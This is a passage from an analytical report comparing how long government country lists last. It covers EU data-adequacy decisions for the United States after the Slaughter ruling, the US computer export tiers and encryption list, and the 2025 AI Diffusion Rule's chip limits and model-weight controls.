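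Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Commerce Department, saw no practical effect from the ruling. He said the FTC could still enforce the promises companies had made, and that its existing settlements and its commitments to the Commission stood. He added that few complaints reach the FTC, because a complainant first goes to the company, then to an independent dispute body, and can also seek binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall, acting head of the Commission's international data flows unit, largely agreed, though she said the assessment was still under way. She stressed that the ruling mainly concerned companies' use of data and did not affect standard contractual clauses.

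Greenstein's answer covers whether the FTC enforces the rules today. The objection is that a president can now dismiss commissioners for enforcing them against a company the president wants to protect, and a record of normal enforcement does not resolve that concern. The Supreme Court did not directly decide whether the president may also give the commissioners orders, but according to Verfassungsblog, its reasoning leaves room for that view. The officials spoke at a panel discussion. It is unclear how the Commission answered the Board's letter.

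The number of certified companies rose by about a third, from more than 2,800 in October 2025 to more than 3,700 in November 2026, a period that included the Supreme Court's ruling. This shows that companies find the framework useful, but it is weaker evidence of how long they expect it to last, because a company can join while keeping standard contractual clauses as a fallback.

### Could the ruling reach the Review Court?

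The Court of Justice struck down both earlier arrangements because of government surveillance, an area in which the FTC has no role. If *Slaughter* also made the Review Court's judges removable at will, the framework would no longer resolve the problem identified in the 2020 judgment. Critics made that claim within hours of the ruling. noyb also argues that the executive order does not bind the president and that he could change it at any time.

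Christakis and his colleagues reject the claim on three grounds. The Supreme Court limited what Congress may impose on a president, but the Review Court's protection comes from the executive itself. The majority expressly left open whether its ruling covers judges on specialised courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary. It also left in place older rulings that allow protection for "inferior officers", whom a department head appoints to a narrow job, and the Review Court's judges fit that description well.

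All three authors had argued in 2022 that the United States could meet the EU's demands without a statute, so they were defending a design they had recommended. Their reading of the American ruling is still persuasive, and Verfassungsblog agrees that *Slaughter* does not prevent a president from binding himself. In 2026 the protection Congress had enacted failed while the one resting on an executive order survived, although many critics had said that only an act of Congress could provide a lasting remedy. A hostile president could still cancel that order more easily than a statute. European judges may also question the value of a president's self-restraint when former members of the oversight board are in court claiming that he ignored it.

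If the framework fell, the loss would also depend on whether the Court of Justice objected to the oversight of companies or of government access. If the court struck it down because the FTC was no longer independent, companies could switch to standard contractual clauses, which do not depend on the FTC. The Review Court and the limits on surveillance would still protect Europeans' data, because they apply whichever legal ground a company uses. If the court instead found the Review Court inadequate, companies relying on contract clauses would face the same problem, and many would struggle to justify sending data at all.

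Verfassungsblog suggests a possible repair, an executive order restoring the independence of the part of the FTC that handles European data, which would put that part on the same footing as the Review Court. The author thinks such an order is unlikely because it would require good faith, and he sees little sign of that on either side.

### When a court could rule on it

Schrems has been moving towards a third case. In March 2026 he said that his decision would depend on the outcome of Latombe's appeal, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reported that he announced ten days after *Slaughter* that he would sue. In August he told the International Association of Privacy Professionals that his team was drafting the complaint, but he had not lodged it by 19 November.

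Schrems's first complaint took 27 months to bring down Safe Harbor. The Court of Justice took 26 months to rule on Privacy Shield after the Irish High Court referred its questions, and the Irish proceedings had already lasted years. A complaint lodged in January 2027 that moved as fast as Schrems's first would produce a judgment in about April 2029. Latombe's appeal should end sooner, but it concerns the law as it stood in 2023, so the Court of Justice has little reason to deal with *Slaughter* in that case.

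The Commission could itself suspend or repeal the decision earlier, but it has never withdrawn a country's listing. In 2013 it kept Safe Harbor in force and negotiated, and it has responded the same way to the events of 2025 and 2026.

### The rest of the list

Fourteen other countries and territories have been on the Commission's list for more than four years. The table gives the date the Commission adopted each decision, with years counted up to 5 December 2026.

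| Listing | Adopted | Years in force |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | July 2000 | 26.4 |
| Canada (commercial organisations) | December 2001 | 25.0 |
| Argentina | June 2003 | 23.4 |
| Guernsey | November 2003 | 23.0 |
| Isle of Man | April 2004 | 22.6 |
| Jersey | May 2008 | 18.6 |
| Faroe Islands | March 2010 | 16.8 |
| Andorra | October 2010 | 16.1 |
| Israel | January 2011 | 15.8 |
| Uruguay | August 2012 | 14.3 |
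| New Zealand | December 2012 | 14.0 |
| Japan | January 2019 | 7.9 |
| United Kingdom | June 2021 | 5.4 |
| South Korea | December 2021 | 5.0 |
| United States: Safe Harbor | July 2000 | 15.2 (struck down) |
| United States: Privacy Shield | July 2016 | 4.0 (struck down) |
| United States: Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | 3.4 |

The Commission adopted the eleven oldest adequacy decisions, from Switzerland to New Zealand, before either the GDPR or the essential equivalence test existed. Each contained a clause limiting national regulators' power to suspend transfers, like the one the Court of Justice struck down in its Safe Harbor judgment. The Commission rewrote the clause in all eleven in December 2016, before anyone sued over it.

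The Commission then had to check whether the eleven countries still qualified. The GDPR required a report by May 2020, but the Commission didn't publish it until January 2024. It found all eleven adequate. Some had strengthened their laws in the meantime. Switzerland revised its data protection act, New Zealand replaced its own, and Israel introduced special rules for data arriving from Europe. The Commission also advised Canada and Israel to write into legislation some protections that existed only in lower-level rules. Adjustments like these help to explain why countries stay on the list. The governments wanted to keep their listings, and none of the changes required them to rewrite the powers of a large intelligence service.

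The United Kingdom's listing was the first with an expiry date. The Commission adopted it in June 2021, after Britain had left the EU, and set it to lapse after four years in case British law moved away from the EU's. The British parliament was still debating a bill to change its data protection law as that date approached, so the Commission extended the listing by six months, to 27 December 2025, to assess the finished act. On 19 December, it renewed the listing until December 2031.

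Twice in one year, Britain would have lost its listing if the Commission had done nothing. The listing is unbroken in the statistics, but a company planning a data centre in 2024 could not have known that it would continue.

The list is still growing. In July 2025 the Commission added the European Patent Organisation, the first international organisation to receive an adequacy decision, and in January 2026 it added Brazil.

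### How often does a listing fail?

The three American findings in the table have been in force for a total of 22.6 years (15.2 + 4.0 + 3.4), and two of them failed. That is a rough failure rate of about 9% a year. At that rate, a new American finding would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years.

The other fourteen listings add up to about 234 years without a failure, but that record is still compatible with some risk. The "rule of three" gives a reasonable upper limit. If a listing has a small chance *p* of failing each year, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* years is about e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. The upper limit for *p* is therefore 3 ÷ 234, or about 1.3% a year. A listing at that limit would have an 88% chance of lasting ten years.

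Brazil and the European Patent Organisation together add little more than two years, so leaving them out makes no difference. Hungary, which the Commission listed in 2000 and which joined the EU in 2004, would add fewer than four years.

The American figure is very uncertain because it rests on only two failures. Its 95% range runs from about 1% to 32% a year, and the lower end is below the limit for the other countries. The concentration of failures in one country is also not conclusive by itself. If all fifteen countries had faced the same risk, and failures were independent, both failures would still have fallen on the same country about one time in thirteen. The judgments are better evidence that the United States is different, because they identified specific features of its surveillance law.

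The general listings for countries omit a narrower finding. In 2004 the Commission declared that the American border agency adequately protected airline passenger data, and in 2006 the Court of Justice annulled that decision because the directive the Commission had relied on did not cover processing for public security. Including this finding in the count would raise the American rate to about 12% a year.

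### What the rates hide

The 9% failure rate assumes that failures are independent, and the two American ones were not. Privacy Shield left in place most of the surveillance law that had troubled the Court of Justice in 2015, and Schrems's complaint was still pending. Because both failures came from the same unresolved dispute, they are weaker evidence of how often findings fail in general than two unrelated failures would be. The Data Privacy Framework's future depends mainly on whether the 2022 executive order resolved that dispute, and the 9% figure is only a starting point for judging this.

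The fourteen clean records also reflect whom people choose to sue. Schrems complained about Facebook because millions of Europeans used it and because Snowden's documents had named it. Nobody has had a similar reason to spend seven years litigating over data transfers to the Faroe Islands. Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, the Faroes and Andorra together have fewer than half a million inhabitants but account for about 97 of the 234 years. Without them, the upper limit rises from 1.3% to about 2.2% a year.

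Even that figure measures only the risk that somebody sues and wins, which can be low for a badly founded listing. Safe Harbor had been in force for almost 13 years when Schrems complained. Its failure rate in early 2013 would have been zero, although the exception that led to its invalidation had been in the text since 2000.

Of the untested listings, the British one has the least reassuring record. Britain has a large intelligence service with extensive powers to collect data in bulk. The Court of Justice ruled against its bulk collection from telecoms companies, and eight months later the Commission listed the country after concluding that newer British legislation contained enough safeguards. No one has yet asked the Court to review that conclusion.

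## Did earlier American country lists for computers and encryption last?

The United States created country tiers for powerful computers in 1995 and a list of favoured countries for encryption in 2000. Both are still in the Export Administration Regulations, and no court has struck down either. But the rules for the computer tiers changed quickly. In the first six years, officials raised the limit for China's tier 27-fold and abolished another tier. The encryption list has gained members and lost none, mainly because little depends on it.

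### What the four computer tiers allowed

Until 1996, American firms needed a licence to sell most countries a computer above 1,500 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculate this figure from a machine's design. It indicates raw capacity, not how fast the machine will do a particular job, according to *Export Controls* by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

President Clinton announced a looser system in October 1995. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS in 2002, put it into effect on 22 January 1996. The first limits appear in the bureau's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996).

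| Tier | Examples | Licence needed | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never | None needed |
| 2 | South Korea, Malaysia, Hungary, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approved |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Civilian generally approved, military case by case |
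| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | For almost any computer | Generally refused |

Officials assigned each country a tier based on its record in weapons nonproliferation agreements, its relations with the United States and the risk that buyers there would pass computers on, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a Congressional Research Service report. For Syria and Sudan, the licence requirement began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the power of Intel's 386, a 1980s personal-computer chip.

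For sales to Tier 3 countries, sellers had to determine themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, so the government reviewed far fewer sales. GAO counted 395 approved licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

### Five increases in six years

The Bureau of Export Administration expected its limits to work for 18 to 24 months. It had estimated that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be on open sale worldwide within two years, and that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had many strategic uses. But it left the limits unchanged for three and a half years, then raised them five times in 31 months, starting with its *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999).

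| Date of rule | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian | Tier 3 limit, military | Countries promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 from January 2000 | Brazil, Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland |
| Early 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 from August 2000 | Romania |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Argentina, Estonia |
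| January 2001 | Tier abolished | 85,000 | 85,000 | All of Tier 2, Lithuania |
| March 2002 | | 190,000 | 190,000 | Latvia |

The civilian limit for Tier 3 doubled about every 15 months on average as officials followed the market. In July 1999 the White House described computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less as "uncontrollable" because they were widely available. Officials had kept a separate limit for military buyers because they believed eight-processor machines were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), agencies dropped that limit once the parts were on sale worldwide. The 2002 limit reportedly matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

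GAO found that officials had based their decisions on what buyers could already get, without first working out which military uses they wanted to prevent. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective. The criticism was fair, but a limit based on military needs would still have failed if buyers could reach it by linking cheap machines together.

By 2006 the unit of measurement, MTOPS, had also become a problem. It could not separate clusters of ordinary processors from the specialised "vector" supercomputers that mattered most to weapons designers, and it overstated the scientific power of some machines by as much as a factor of two. The United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on a replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating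 Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the new measure, which counts only high-precision calculations and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit for Tier 3 was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3). This limit also became outdated, and by the end of 2018 it was 29 trillion.

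### Who moved between tiers

The Bureau promoted at least ten countries individually between 1999 and 2006. Of these, Romania, Estonia, Lithuania, Latvia and Bulgaria left Tier 3, and all five joined NATO in 2004. When the Bureau moved Bulgaria to Tier 1 in 2006, it cited the country's membership in NATO and four international export-control groups, and its success in strengthening its own controls.

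Demotions attracted less attention. Cambodia and Macau were not in Tier 3 under the January 1996 rule, but both were by October 2000.

The largest change came when the Bureau of Export Administration merged Tier 2 into Tier 1 in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), because it judged that the Tier 2 countries posed no proliferation or security threat to the United States. Malaysia was one of those countries, and the November 2026 chip rule has since put it back under a licence requirement.

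### Congress adds a waiting period

In 1997 several American computers exported without a licence reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military buyer, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Russia had obtained 16 IBM machines for its weapons centre at Sarov. After two years of negotiation, it moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

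In April 1997 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, urged Congress to require a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to Tier 3. The House of Representatives agreed but the Senate did not, and they compromised on section 1211 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. President Clinton signed the act that November, after his administration had fought the section, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*.

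Section 1211 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending such a computer to Tier 3. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the arms control agency. If any agency objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

The act also let the President raise the notice threshold only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change, and remove a country from Tier 3 only after 120 days. He could not remove China or Russia, which are nuclear powers outside NATO, or India, Israel and Pakistan, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He could add a country without waiting.

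### Did section 1211 slow revision?

Section 1211 delayed parts of each revision but did not make revisions less frequent. The gap before the first increase had already lasted 22 months when the act became law, so the act can explain only part of it. Afterwards, officials revised the limits more often than they ever had. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had predicted that the 180-day wait would "create an incentive to do something sooner rather than later".

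The Bureau had to wait to raise the notice threshold but could raise the civilian licensing limit at once. In August 1999 a Chinese bank could therefore buy a 10,000-MTOPS computer without a licence if the seller gave notice and no agency objected. Military buyers had to wait until January 2000 for their higher limit.

By 2000 technology was advancing faster than the procedure for raising the notice threshold. President Clinton reported a new threshold of 28,000 MTOPS to Congress on 30 August 2000, and it took effect on 26 February 2001. By then he had announced a threshold of 85,000, which applied from 20 March, so the 28,000 threshold was in force for 22 days. The second wait was shorter because Congress had cut the waiting period to 60 days in October 2000, according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*.

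Countries leaving Tier 3 waited longer. Argentina moved from Tier 2 to Tier 1 on the day the Bureau published its October 2000 rule, but Estonia, in Tier 3, could not move until 28 December. The Bureau printed the wrong date for Estonia in part of the rule and corrected it three weeks later.

The notices had some effect on security. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing cited GAO's finding that the government required a formal licence application after more than 10% of the notices.

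### Why the encryption list has been steadier

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition. President Clinton then moved control of commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department. His order suggested controls that would promote "key recovery", an arrangement in which a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain. Industry resisted, and in January 2000 the administration let firms export encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to private customers in most of the world.

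In October 2000 the Bureau added a list of countries whose customers, including governments, could receive products without waiting for that review to finish. The list covered the fifteen EU members of the time and eight other countries, among them Japan, Australia, Poland and Switzerland. It is now Supplement No. 3 to Part 740 of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS has since added newer EU members and a few other allies, such as Canada and Turkey, and has not removed any country.

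One reason for this stability is that exceptions cover most encryption exports to most countries, whether or not the country is on the list. Exports of phones and web browsers, which contain strong encryption, barely depend on it. The list matters mainly for more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment. Firms can ship these to a listed country as soon as they apply for a review, but for other countries they must wait 30 days and may need a licence if the customer is a government. A country would therefore lose little by being removed from the list and has little reason to mount a diplomatic campaign to join it.

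The permission also has no limit on encryption strength, so officials do not have to raise one as technology improves. And nearly all the members are EU or NATO countries, whose relations with the United States have changed less than those of the countries in Computer Tier 3.

The encryption list's stability is therefore weak evidence that a more valuable list would last. That stability may partly reflect neglect, since South Korea and India belong to BIS's most favoured general group, Country Group A:5, but neither is on the list.

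### India's promotion and Hong Kong's demotion

On 3 August 2018, BIS moved India from Group A:6 to the more favoured Group A:5. Exporters could then use a licence exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, to send India many sensitive goods that had needed individual licences. The main reasons BIS gave were that the United States had recognised India as a "Major Defense Partner" in 2016 and that India had since joined three of the four main international export-control groups, all but the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

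Even after the promotion, India remains in the restrictive Computer Tier 3. Section 1211 bars the government from removing it because India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The law was written to control computers of 2,000 MTOPS, and it is still in force although the reason for that threshold no longer applies.

Hong Kong moved the other way. Under a 1992 law, the United States treated it separately from mainland China for trade, even after Britain returned the territory to China in 1997. Many goods that needed a licence for export to the mainland could go to Hong Kong without one. On 27 May 2020, as Beijing prepared to impose a national security law, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told Congress that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify separate treatment.

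On 29 June the Commerce Department announced that it would suspend Hong Kong's more favourable licence exceptions the next day, citing the risk that sensitive technology would reach the Chinese military or security services. In December, BIS removed Hong Kong as a separate destination from its regulations. Separate treatment had lasted for 23 years after the handover.

### How the lists fare on the four measures

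The American lists held up better legally than the European findings for the United States, even though the computer tiers began without a permanent statute behind them. The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the regulations, had expired in August 1994, and presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers for most of the next 24 years. Congress replaced the act in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act. Most changes to the tiers loosened controls, which gave exporters little reason to sue. In Europe, by contrast, Schrems challenged permission to send data abroad.

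The terms of the computer tiers were the least stable part. The October 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS lasted 14 weeks before the Bureau raised it to 85,000. Any limit on computing power, including those in the AI Diffusion Rule, is likely to become outdated in the same way if hardware keeps improving and buyers can get it elsewhere.

Membership changed more slowly. Of the 49 countries in Tier 3 in January 1996, only four had left by mid-2002. Promotions usually followed years of diplomacy and were partly predictable because the countries were joining alliances or export-control groups. Hong Kong was demoted after a political break, and its long record of separate treatment had given exporters little warning.

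The Bureau treated its computer rules as a military or foreign affairs function, which exempted them from the usual requirements for public comment and a delay before taking effect. Congress added waiting periods only for loosening controls, to give itself time to object. No equivalent rule gave a country or its suppliers time to prepare for a move to a stricter tier.

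## Why did the three-tier AI Diffusion Rule fail before it took effect?

The AI Diffusion Rule failed because the administration that wrote it left office before any company had to comply, and because few governments or companies lost much when the next administration dropped it. The Biden administration published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before its term ended, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. The rule limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, including many countries that had never needed a licence. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule.

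### A licence for every country, then exceptions

Earlier American chip controls aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from China and a few other countries, while the 2025 rule dealt with large numbers of chips anywhere. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a developer needs thousands of advanced chips for several months to train one of the strongest models, so a government that controls large shipments can influence where training happens. The bureau wanted companies to build the largest chip clusters in countries with a low risk of diversion, and to store the weights of the strongest American models abroad only under strict security.

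The rule began by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any country. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some less powerful chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that lawyers used as a yardstick for the rule, has a TPP of about 15,800.

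BIS then sorted destinations into three groups and eased the requirement for two of them.

The favoured group had 19 members: the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Norway and the United Kingdom). The law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* counts 18 because it leaves out the United States, while Steptoe counts 19. BIS said it chose places whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests. It did not publish an assessment of any individual country.

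The embargoed group was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which includes China. BIS kept its existing strict rules for these destinations, with a presumption of denial for licence applications.

Every other country was in the middle group, including Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and Singapore. The limits did not cover chips that manufacturers sent to private factories and warehouses in these countries for production or storage, and graphics chips not designed or marketed for data centres needed no licence.

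### How many chips a middle country could buy

A buyer in the middle group could obtain data-centre chips in several ways. The H100 conversions in this table are Steptoe's, except for the doubled allocation, which follows from them.

| Permission | Who shared the limit | Limit in TPP | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, no licence | One buyer, including its parent company | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
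| Ordinary licence | All buyers in a country | 790 million in total for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licence, after the government gave security assurances | All buyers in a country | Up to 1,580 million for 2025–2027 | 100,000 |
| National authorisation | One approved company in one country | 1,582.5 million by the end of 2025 | 100,000 |
| | | 4,272.75 million by the end of 2026 | 270,000 |
| | | 5,064 million in 2027 | 320,000 |

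The limits for approved companies were cumulative. A company with 100,000 chips at the end of 2025 could add 170,000 in 2026 before reaching that year's limit of 270,000. BIS set the limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The limits grew eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and 2027.

The ordinary country allocation did not grow over the three years. It was the same for every country, so India and Malta were each allowed 50,000 chips. Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would refuse further licences.

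National authorisation was demanding. A company had to have no ties to the Chinese military and had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain. Its data centres had to meet the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. The server rooms could not have windows, and the centres needed an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time unless guards patrolled around the clock. The company had to report its chip count to BIS twice a year. The guidelines also required an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the authorisation if either government ended that arrangement.

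Companies based in the favoured group could apply for a universal authorisation to build data centres throughout the middle group. The authorisation required them to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in favoured countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American holders also had to keep at least half in the United States.

Under the rule, an American cloud company with a universal authorisation and the equivalent of 1 million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least another 250,000 there or in other favoured countries. It could have put the remaining 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four middle-group countries to use its full share.

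### The weights of the strongest closed models

BIS created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Steptoe estimated that this much training would cost about $70 million. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse if the recipient was headquartered outside the favoured group. Companies headquartered inside the favoured group could store the weights in their own secure facilities anywhere except in countries in the embargoed group.

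The classification excluded published weights, because anyone could already copy them. It also excluded closed models trained with less computation than a model as capable as the best published one. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved, without a new rule from BIS.

Because almost every developer trains on chips made with American technology, BIS also claimed authority over qualifying models trained abroad. A Swiss company that trained a closed model in Switzerland on Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence to send the weights to Austria.

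The rule did not restrict hosted access, so users in middle-tier countries could still send prompts to any American model over the internet. BIS presented this as a way to share the benefits of AI without giving away the weights. Its letter to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted this kind of access.

### A German and a Polish data centre

The rule put ten of the EU's 27 members in the favoured group and the other 17 in the middle group. A German company and a Polish company that each wanted to build a data centre at home with 60,000 H100s would therefore have faced different rules.

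The German company would need no licence. It would sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to prohibited users, and its supplier would forward the certificate to BIS because the order exceeded about 16,000 chips. The company could then order another 60,000.

The Polish company could buy 1,700 chips a year without a licence. To buy more, it would have to apply, with a signed purchase order, for part of the 50,000 chips allocated to Poland through 2027. Even if it received the entire allocation, it could buy only 55,100 chips by then (50,000 + 3 × 1,700). It could build the full data centre if it won a national authorisation, or if Poland gave assurances and BIS raised the country's allocation. A Portuguese company would face the same limits.

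Unlike the German company, the Polish company would have needed a licence even for a data centre in Berlin, because the exemption depended on the location of a buyer's headquarters as well as its data centre. The regulation was unclear about how BIS would judge such an application, since one clause gave preference to data centres in favoured countries and another applied the country limits to companies from outside them.

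A German company with a universal authorisation could have built the data centre in Poland instead, but only if it owned about 860,000 H100s worldwide (60,000 ÷ 0.07). Only a very large cloud company could have owned that many, so the rule favoured the largest firms even within the favoured group.

This arrangement conflicted with the EU's single market, in which a company can normally sell goods or services in every member state on the same terms. The German buyer's certificate barred it from reselling its chips to a Polish company without American permission, and from renting them to a Portuguese company to train a model above the weight threshold. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. Few European projects were near the threshold, so the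 chip shortage in 17 countries would probably have mattered sooner than the limit on training.

The European Commission objected on the day the White House announced the rule, saying in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided member states into tiers and endangered the EU's common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

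BIS could plausibly justify treating EU member states differently. EU law sets common rules for exports of sensitive goods, but national authorities issue the licences and enforce them, so the risk of diversion can differ between member states. Once chips are inside the EU, though, they can move freely from Germany to Poland, which makes a national ceiling hard to enforce. And without a published assessment, Poland could not know what it had to improve to join the favoured group.

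### The case for the rule

Defenders argued that the existing controls could be evaded. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy advanced chips. Defenders said a licence requirement for every country would show BIS where chips were going, and a ceiling would limit how many could be diverted through any one country. According to Steptoe, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2023 that smugglers could take up to 12,500 chips a year into China. Steptoe thought the true number might be much higher.

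But the small-order exception left a gap of about the same size. Eight front companies, each buying 1,700 chips a year, could have obtained 13,600 without a licence. BIS had tried to prevent this by counting purchases by a parent company and its subsidiaries together, and by requiring sellers to give advance notice of any shipment of more than about 200 chips. Those safeguards would catch a careless smuggler, but one who hid the front companies' ownership could evade them unless BIS checked the reports. Some former officials suggested cutting the allowance to about 500 chips.

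Even without smuggling, there was an argument for limiting where companies trained the strongest models. Jenner & Block notes that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to build large AI industries and had their own foreign policies. Without limits, companies might have moved the largest clusters to wherever money and electricity were plentiful, and the host government could then have seized the chips or pressured their owner. Because of this risk, BIS required approved companies to have procedures against seizure. It also barred them from training models above the weight threshold in a middle country without permission, however many chips they had there.

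Critics replied that the limits were too small for commercial demand. Steptoe calculated that 320,000 chips would use at most about 0.2 gigawatts, while Goldman Sachs expected AI data centres to add 68 gigawatts of demand worldwide by 2027. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the 320,000-chip limit applied to each approved company in each country, and several could have operated in the same country. The criticism is stronger for companies without an authorisation, which would have had to share 50,000 chips with everyone else in their country.

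BIS also claimed that a published three-year schedule would be more predictable than separate decisions on each sale. That was true while the schedule lasted, but BIS set no limits beyond 2027, and a company planning a data centre in 2025 might not have received its last chips until after that.

### The objections

The most common objection was commercial. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", and the Semiconductor Industry Association also protested, according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden’s AI chip sales restrictions*. Other AI companies publicly supported the rule. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw it, warning that it would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes.

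The defenders' best reply was that China had little to sell. In May 2025 Steptoe estimated that China's best chip was four years behind American chips and that its total computing capacity was about a tenth of America's. China also needed its chips at home. This argument was good for 2025 but weaker for the longer term, because buyers who expect American limits to last have a reason to invest in alternatives early.

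Governments in the middle tier, including close American partners such as Poland and Israel, objected to their rank as well as their allocation. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, warned that the limits could harm Poland's plan to digitalise its economy by 2035 and could force middle-tier countries to import the most advanced models. It also expected unequal access to cause tension within the EU. BIS had left hosted access to models unrestricted, and a government could double its allocation by giving assurances, but hosted access was a poor substitute for a country that wanted its own computing capacity.

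Most of these predictions can't be tested because BIS never enforced the rule. Later events partly support the concern about diversion behind the rule. In November 2026, under an administration that had condemned the rule, BIS found an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in five countries, all from the middle group. That finding supports requiring licences for a few countries more than it supports limits on about 150.

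### Who would have defended it

The rule gave its favoured countries little they did not already have. A German buyer had needed no licence in 2024, but under the new rule it had to sign a certificate to keep buying without one. It gained an advantage over Polish competitors, but Germany also belonged to the EU, whose Commission was protesting on Poland's behalf. By contrast, countries on the EU's adequacy list gain a right that others lack and have reason to protect it.

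The 1996 tiers for computer exports replaced stricter controls, so most countries were better off under them, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule tightened controls for most of its middle tier. The main exceptions were countries that had needed licences since October 2023, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. The rule offered these countries a presumption of approval up to a limit, but the biggest Gulf buyers wanted far more than the limit allowed.

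The new administration might also have preferred to negotiate country by country, as in the Gulf. President Trump was visiting the region the week the rule was withdrawn, and Steptoe expected him to announce large chip sales that the rule would have blocked, to the Emirati AI company G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain. A fixed limit for every country would have left him with less to offer, although a government could still earn a higher limit by giving assurances.

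### Withdrawal by press release

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a simpler replacement.

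The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the rule two days before the shared deadline for public comments and compliance. It had delayed compliance partly to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it, and it received 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The rule stayed in the regulations after it was abandoned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) still listed the 19 favoured destinations in late July. The space below that list, for countries that had earned a higher allocation by giving assurances, was still empty.

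Deleting the rule would have caused a problem, because BIS had merged an older control into its new worldwide licence requirement. The older control, a central part of the controls on China, dated from 2023 and required licences for Chinese-owned buyers anywhere in the world. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters were unsure whether the older one still applied outside China. About a year later, in 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains.

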